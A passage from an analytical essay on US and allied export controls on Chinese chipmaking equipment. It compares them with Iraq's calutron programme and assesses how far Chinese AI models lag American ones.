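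The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China's ruling party, looked beyond lithography and obtained sales data from the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. China spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, and state-owned companies accounted for 69% of that. The committee concluded that bans on named companies affect those companies but do not stop China from building its industry, partly because newer firms can buy in their place.

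It therefore recommended countrywide controls on all equipment that can process 300 mm wafers. That would probably include many packaging tools, since chipmakers build silicon interposers and bond stacked chips on wafers of that size. The committee also wanted to restrict components that China needs for its own chipmaking machines. CNAS proposes adding Germany, which supplies lenses, and South Korea, which supplies HBM, to the alliance. If China's new immersion machine uses Zeiss lenses, controls on German parts could slow a route that a ban on ASML's machines would leave open.

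Fedasiuk and Torres propose defining controlled machines by measurable performance, such as how accurately they align layers. The nuclear list already defines separators this way. SMIC's trial of a 28 nm-class machine on 7 nm chips showed that a machine's intended node is a poor guide to what it can do. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that China might import a machine in pieces, but think assembling it would be much harder than buying it whole.

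### How much a ban could still achieve

China already has a large stock of immersion machines. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that one of ASML's common models could make 2.4 million exposures a year if it never stopped. Suppose SMIC achieves half of that and each wafer needs 100 immersion exposures, which is probably too many. Huawei's planned Ascend 950s for 2026 would need about 11,500 wafers a month at a poor yield of 14%. This gives:

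- 1.2 million exposures / 100 = 12,000 wafers a year from each machine
- 11,500 × 12 = 138,000 wafers a year for the Ascend 950s
- 138,000 / 12,000 = about 12 machines

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that about 350 advanced lithography machines are already operating. Many belong to companies that make other products, and SMIC also needs its machines for phone chips. But a ban on new sales alone would probably not reduce China's output of AI processors for some time. It could do more to slow expansion, including in memory production, because CXMT also needs immersion machines.

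CNAS says that ending maintenance would significantly degrade the existing machines within a year, because only ASML can do the maintenance they need every six months. That six-month interval comes from a single expert, and no one has cut off a fleet of this size before. If a dozen machines are enough for Huawei's AI chips, Chinese engineers could concentrate on maintaining those, using spare parts from the others. But they would lack ASML's software and its experience in keeping layers aligned, so yields might still fall.

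The same measures could speed up Chinese toolmaking. ASML has made this argument against the MATCH Act, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). CNAS replies that it is too late to prevent this, since China has pursued self-sufficiency for more than a decade. The House committee found a Chinese roadmap from 2015, well before the broad controls, that called for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030.

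The roadmap is good evidence that China would keep pursuing its goal if controls were lifted, but weaker evidence about how quickly it would get there. Chinese factories have been reluctant to try domestic machines, and a ban on ASML's would leave them with little choice. CNAS counters that China has few lithography engineers and would have to divide them between repairing old machines and developing new ones. Both effects are plausible, so a ban might reduce chip production in the next few years while giving Chinese toolmakers more customers later.

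### Who would pay

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Equipment makers fund research largely from sales, so a large loss could slow the development of ASML's next machines. However, the House committee reports that some of the toolmakers acknowledge they do not need China for long-term growth. China's share of ASML's revenue has already fallen from more than a third in 2024 to about a fifth.

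CNAS acknowledges that allied equipment makers would lose business while American chip and AI companies would face less Chinese competition. It thinks allies should accept this because they would all benefit from American leadership in AI. The Dutch government disagrees. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The Dutch lower house also took the unusual step of writing to Congress (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS om ASML te ontzien bij exportbeperking*).

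The Dutch are also defending their right to decide what their companies export. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that they are working with Germany, France and the European Commission, and would ask Washington not to apply the proposed restrictions if they became law. The United States might still make the Dutch comply, because ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from its Californian subsidiary Cymer. But an ally that complies unwillingly may enforce the rules less carefully and has a reason to replace American parts.

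Commercial interest also delayed action by the nuclear suppliers until a war revealed what their exports had helped to build. They then agreed by consensus on conditions that applied to every member, so that none could win business by being less strict. The MATCH Act's sponsors also want equal treatment for suppliers, but they would impose it if negotiations failed.

### A hidden plant and chips on public sale

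Iraq hid its plant and its purpose, and its separate orders gave suppliers little warning. Bombing and inspections had stopped the calutrons by the time suppliers wrote the dual-use rules, so the rules could only make the method harder for the next country to use.

China's route is much easier to see than Iraq's was. Huawei sells its phones to the public, so outsiders can take them apart and find which chip layers need quadruple patterning, and therefore what kind of machine SMIC depends on. Suppliers can then aim controls at those machines while China is still expanding the route.

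Teardowns do not reveal yields or production totals, so governments would struggle to judge whether a new control was working. A fall in shipments might equally come from worn-out lithography machines or a shortage of HBM. The purpose of a particular sale can also be as hard to verify as it was in Iraq, because SMIC could order a machine for a factory that makes older chips and then move it to an advanced one. The House committee has suggested putting tracking devices on exported machines.

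Once Iraq's calutrons were discovered, inspectors could demand access and have the equipment destroyed, because Iraq had broken its inspection agreement and the ceasefire bound it to give up its programme. China breaks no comparable agreement by making 7 nm chips. Foreign governments can refuse to supply it, but they have no right to inspect or close SMIC's factories.

Open debate about new controls gives China time to prepare. The MATCH Act's passage through Congress, followed by 150 days of negotiation with allies, would give Chinese companies another chance to stock up on machines and spare parts. Ending maintenance would also mean that ASML's engineers, who work inside Chinese chip factories, could no longer see how the machines there are being used.

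## When a costly route is good enough

Iraq's calutrons suggest an argument about chip controls. Iraq had little advanced industry, yet it found a way to enrich uranium that suppliers had not thought to block. A country as rich as China should therefore be able to do without EUV. In steps, the argument is:

1. A determined state will pay for an inefficient route.
2. The route reaches the capability the state wants.
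3. Suppliers cannot deny all of the route's inputs.
4. Therefore the chokepoint fails.

The argument leaves out time. Iraq might eventually have made its 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium, but the war came first. It is also unclear what counts as failure. A route that takes ten extra years defeats a control meant to stop a country for good, but not one meant to delay it.

### Whether the state will pay

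Iraq was willing to pay, and China is spending far more. According to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), the third phase of China's main state chip fund has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion). A newer national venture fund, which covers AI and other technologies as well as chips, is meant to raise up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) and invest it over 15 to 20 years. The money does not always arrive quickly, as corruption scandals made officials cautious about paying out the chip fund. Other chip companies are also wary of Huawei's growing power over the industry.

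Denying a state a technology can make it more determined. Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign machines, and American Affairs argues that they would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic ones without US controls. Israel's attack on Osirak had a similar effect in Iraq. By Braut-Hegghammer's account, it set off a secret weapons programme.

The Chinese government can subsidize chip factories with low yields, and it is clearly willing to. The Chinese AI developers who have to use the chips are less willing to pay for them, since they still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

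### Whether suppliers can deny the inputs

A costly route is good enough only if the country can buy, make or replace every input the route requires. The lack of one input can stop a factory, so suppliers do not need to deny them all. Iraq could look for iron, pumps and power supplies in many countries until the 1990 embargo closed off all of those sources at once. China has the same problem with a few inputs, such as ASML's machines and their servicing.

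Some denials have been less effective than the control lists suggest. American Affairs reports that the flash-memory maker YMTC has worked without new American tools since 2022, and CXMT since January 2025. It also reports that blacklisted chip designers, including Huawei's, seem to get advanced American design software, upgrades and support through a secondary market. If so, Huawei has partly evaded that control instead of replacing the software.

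These examples mostly concern American products that had substitutes or leaked through resellers. The same article says that SMIC still relies on ASML's machines for its most advanced chips, and that full freedom from US technology is "still quite distant". So the claim that China can secure every input it needs is unproven, and lithography is the most likely exception.

### Fixed goals and relative goals

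Whether a route gives a state the capability it wants depends on whether the goal is fixed or relative. A first bomb is a fixed goal because it takes a certain amount of material, whatever other countries have. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 last for thousands of years or more, so every gram from a slow plant counts towards the total. AI as good as the best in the world is a relative goal because the target moves whenever a rival improves. Chips also wear out, and newer ones make them uneconomic even sooner.

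Suppose a leader makes 100 units of something each year and a follower makes 5. The follower wants 30 units.

| | After 2 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's total | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Follower's total | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Gap | 190 | 570 | 950 |
| Follower's stock if units last four years | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The follower takes six years to reach its fixed target, which the leader reached in less than four months. It also falls further behind the leader by 95 units each year. If the units wear out after four years, the follower's stock never passes 20, so it never reaches the fixed target.

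The follower can close the gap only by growing faster than the leader. If its yearly output started at 5% of the leader's and that share doubled every year, it would match the leader's after 4.3 years, because log(20) / log(2) = 4.3. A projection that China will never catch up therefore depends on growth rates as well as today's 5%.

Training an AI model has features of both goals. A training run needs a certain number of operations, which slow chips can also complete if given more time. A developer with 5% of the leader's computing speed would need 2,000 days for a run that takes the leader 100. But if better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, the developer could wait about 20 months, train for about 11, and have the model after two and a half years instead of five and a half. The model would be as good as the leader's old one, but the leader would have a better one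 by then.

### Hard cases

Some AI goals are fixed. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had strong abilities of the same kind five months later. GLM-5.3 was made by the Beijing company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, and is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the US government's testing centre also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

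Zhipu reached a fixed level of capability without catching up with the leaders. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models.

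A fixed level of hacking ability loses value if defenders improve. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 cannot exploit the flaws they have since repaired. Organisations that are slow to repair their systems remain exposed even to weaker models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP, describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in autumn 2026. Public reports said the attacker had used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

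Everyday business use is another fairly fixed goal. A company that wants a model to sort customer complaints gains little from one that can also do research mathematics. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American ones. It compared the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment and DJI's drones, which spread because they were affordable and good enough.

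Even a good-enough model needs chips for as long as people use it. China may therefore reach the quality it wants for domestic use and still be unable to offer the model to everyone at full speed, as happened to DeepSeek with V4. The required quality is fixed, but the total amount of computing is not, so slow production can build up the supply of chips only until the old ones wear out.

Nuclear goals can also be relative. At its planned rate of about 13 kg a year, Al Tarmiya would have needed more than 1,100 years to make enough uranium for 1,000 bombs, at 15 kg per bomb. The United States had over 30,000 warheads at its peak in the 1960s, and a country trying to match that could not have relied on calutrons. But a nuclear power does not have to join an arms race. For decades China kept at most a few hundred warheads while the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands, because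 it wanted only enough to deter an attack.

The state's strategy therefore matters as well as the technology. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that AI companies, too, "might not even be 'racing' toward the same thing". Some Chinese developers may prefer to offer a somewhat weaker model at a much lower price.

### Published comparisons of chips with fissile material

Several authors have compared AI chips with bomb material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) draws an analogy between computing power and uranium, and argues that governments can use chips to govern AI because large data centres are detectable, suppliers can exclude buyers, chips can be counted, and a few companies dominate the supply chain.

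*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material. The proposal mainly targets terrorists and other rogue actors. To restrain a rival great power, the paper relies on deterrence, in which each side expects the others to sabotage any attempt to gain dominance through AI.

The comparison works better for the supply of chips at a given moment than over time, because the uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same while the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Sastry and colleagues list more efficient algorithms among the limits of governing AI through chips. Falling computation needs are a problem for the plan to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. A terrorist group wants a fixed capability, which takes fewer and fewer chips, and it may be able to download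 the finished model.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the nuclear comparison more broadly in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology that spreads through the whole economy, so rules designed for a narrow class of weapons do not suit it. This is a good objection to copying the nuclear control system, since withholding chips affects hospitals and shops as well as armies. Nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem with magnet iron and graphite, and left both uncontrolled. The objection is weaker against the claim that advanced chips are a scarce input that suppliers can withhold.

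### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Analysts usually express the gap as a lag, which is how long ago the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The lag depends on the tests used. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own set, including some unpublished tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared two indexes after the Beijing company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

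| Chinese model | Period or date | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at each time | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | June 2026 | CAISI | About 4 months |
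| Kimi K3, mostly coding and agent tasks | July 2026 | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the broad measures for 2026 therefore show a lag of between four and eight months. The shorter lags come from tests that a developer chose itself or from an index weighted towards particular skills.

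CAISI's figures for DeepSeek are more convincing than DeepSeek's own, even though CAISI belongs to a rival government. It committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it checked that its setup could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were close on familiar tests but far apart on new ones. GPT-5.5 scored 99% and V4-Pro 96% on a 2025 mathematics competition, but on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4-Pro 44%.

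When two models both score close to the maximum on a test, a gap of a few points can hide a large difference in ability. Percentages can therefore make the gap between US and Chinese models look smaller than it is. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford University's figure of 2.7% between the two countries' top models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%.

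CAISI's own scale avoids some of this by taking account of how hard each task is. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on it and V4-Pro 800, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

- Ratio of the odds: 10^(460/400) = 14
- If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 14/15, or 93%, of the time

The time since leading models were at Chinese models' current level can also understate how long Chinese models will take to catch up. The analyst scaling01 calls the first a backward-looking gap and the second a forward-looking gap. By extending past trends, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's overall score in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Zhipu reached a similar level at building exploits in less than half that time, so a developer can match one ability long before it matches the full range. Release dates also understate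 the lead, because Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement.

Kimi K3 is uneven in the opposite way. Soon after its release, it ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence, according to the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest leading models.

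By November, reports differed on the size of the American lead. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. A week later Ahmed warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. They could both be right, since the committee was writing about national security and Ahmed about models in general.

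### What the lag implies about hardware

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, did together, according to Epoch AI. If better methods alone made up for a tenfold shortage, the computation needed for a given result would have to fall at these rates:

- Seven-month lag: 10^(12/7) = about 50-fold a year
- Four-month lag: 10^(12/4) = 1,000-fold a year

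The second rate is far above any of the published estimates. Epoch AI suggests part of the explanation by asking which sources of efficiency help developers with few chips more than those with many. New inventions do not favor developers with few chips, partly because richer companies can pay more for talent. Copying published ideas helps them, but a new training run may take three months, during which the leaders improve further.

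Distillation from stronger models does pass the test, and Epoch AI guesses that it could narrow a tenfold gap severalfold. If it narrowed the gap to threefold, a seven-month lag would require progress of about 7-fold a year, and a four-month lag would require 27-fold. Both rates are within the range of existing estimates. This rough calculation shows how a large chip shortage could produce a lag of months instead of years, as long as the follower can learn from the leader.

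The published lags do not show how China would fare with only its own chips. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate Chinese developers' homegrown capabilities from those they derive from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help American models give researchers. Because the lags measure both together, they are good evidence that Chinese developers have found ways to keep up, but weak evidence that multipatterning and Huawei's clusters have replaced what EUV provides.

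### The case that the gap will widen

Epoch AI thinks that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the gap in computing power has not grown much, and that this may change. American companies are building data centres on a larger scale than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. Chinese companies depend on a domestic chip industry that makes a few per cent of what Nvidia does. A shortage of computing power also slows their research, because AI companies use most of their computation for experiments.

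AI that helps with AI research could widen the gap further. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers, so its models' lead could grow even if its hardware lead stays the same. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, has said the gap may be widening. scaling01 adds that American companies were holding back their strongest models in the summer of 2026, which would make Chinese models look closer than they were.

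The measurements do not yet support this prediction. The lags recorded in the first half of 2026 were mostly no longer than the average since 2023, and some were shorter. But much of the new American computing power was not yet in use, so the prediction has hardly been tested. Epoch AI's forecast covers only two or three years. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in that time and is less sure about what follows.

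### The case that controls are futile

American Affairs states flatly that the chokepoint strategy has failed. It argues that the controls gave every factory a reason to buy Chinese machines, which Chinese industrial policy had struggled to do. The article predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese chip factory will be able to run with half its tools made in China, and that toolmakers will gain experience in memory factories, where the work is somewhat easier, and later apply it to processors.

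The article's estimate of China's present capacity also supports this view. According to the article, SMIC has enough ASML machines to process about 70,000 advanced wafers a month, and Chinese factories together could approach 100,000 a month by the end of 2026. At 30 good dies per wafer, 100,000 wafers would give 3 million AI dies. The article treats this as an upper bound for a whole year, but on its own figures the factories could process those 100,000 wafers in a month. If the capacity estimate is right, neither lithography nor yield is the main limit on Huawei's output.

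Yet Huawei makes far fewer chips than that, because it is short of HBM. The article predicts that CXMT will make mostly older kinds of HBM in 2026. China has made real progress in toolmaking, but the controls have so far kept its supply of AI chips to a small fraction of America's. Whether the controls have failed depends on their purpose. They did not keep China from making any advanced chips, but by the end of 2026 they had still kept it from matching American computing power.

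### The case that controls buy limited time

CNAS accepts that restrictions will not change China's aim but defends them because they slow China down. Its best example is EUV. The Dutch government has withheld the machines since 2019, and China's prototype will not be commercially useful before 2030, a delay of at least 11 years. Multipatterning still let China make useful chips in the meantime.

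A delay is valuable only if someone uses the time. The five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 gave defenders time to find and repair flaws in critical software. Nobody can say how much of that lead came from chip controls, but it shows that a few months can be useful. tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to slow down together so that researchers have more time to make AI safe. They argue that, for this purpose, the current lag matters less than how it would change if the leaders slowed down.

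Whether China would catch up during an American pause depends on where Chinese progress comes from. If much of it comes from distilling American models, slower American progress would leave less to copy, and China would slow down too. If it comes mainly from Chinese chips and talent, China could use the pause to catch up. tilmanr and Schaeffer pay particular attention to distillation because its influence may be large and it looks easier to stop than most other sources of help.

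Chinese toolmakers also gain customers during that time, which may leave foreign suppliers with less to withhold later. Iraq had learned to build separators by 1990, but it still relied on imported materials and parts when war and inspections ended its programme.
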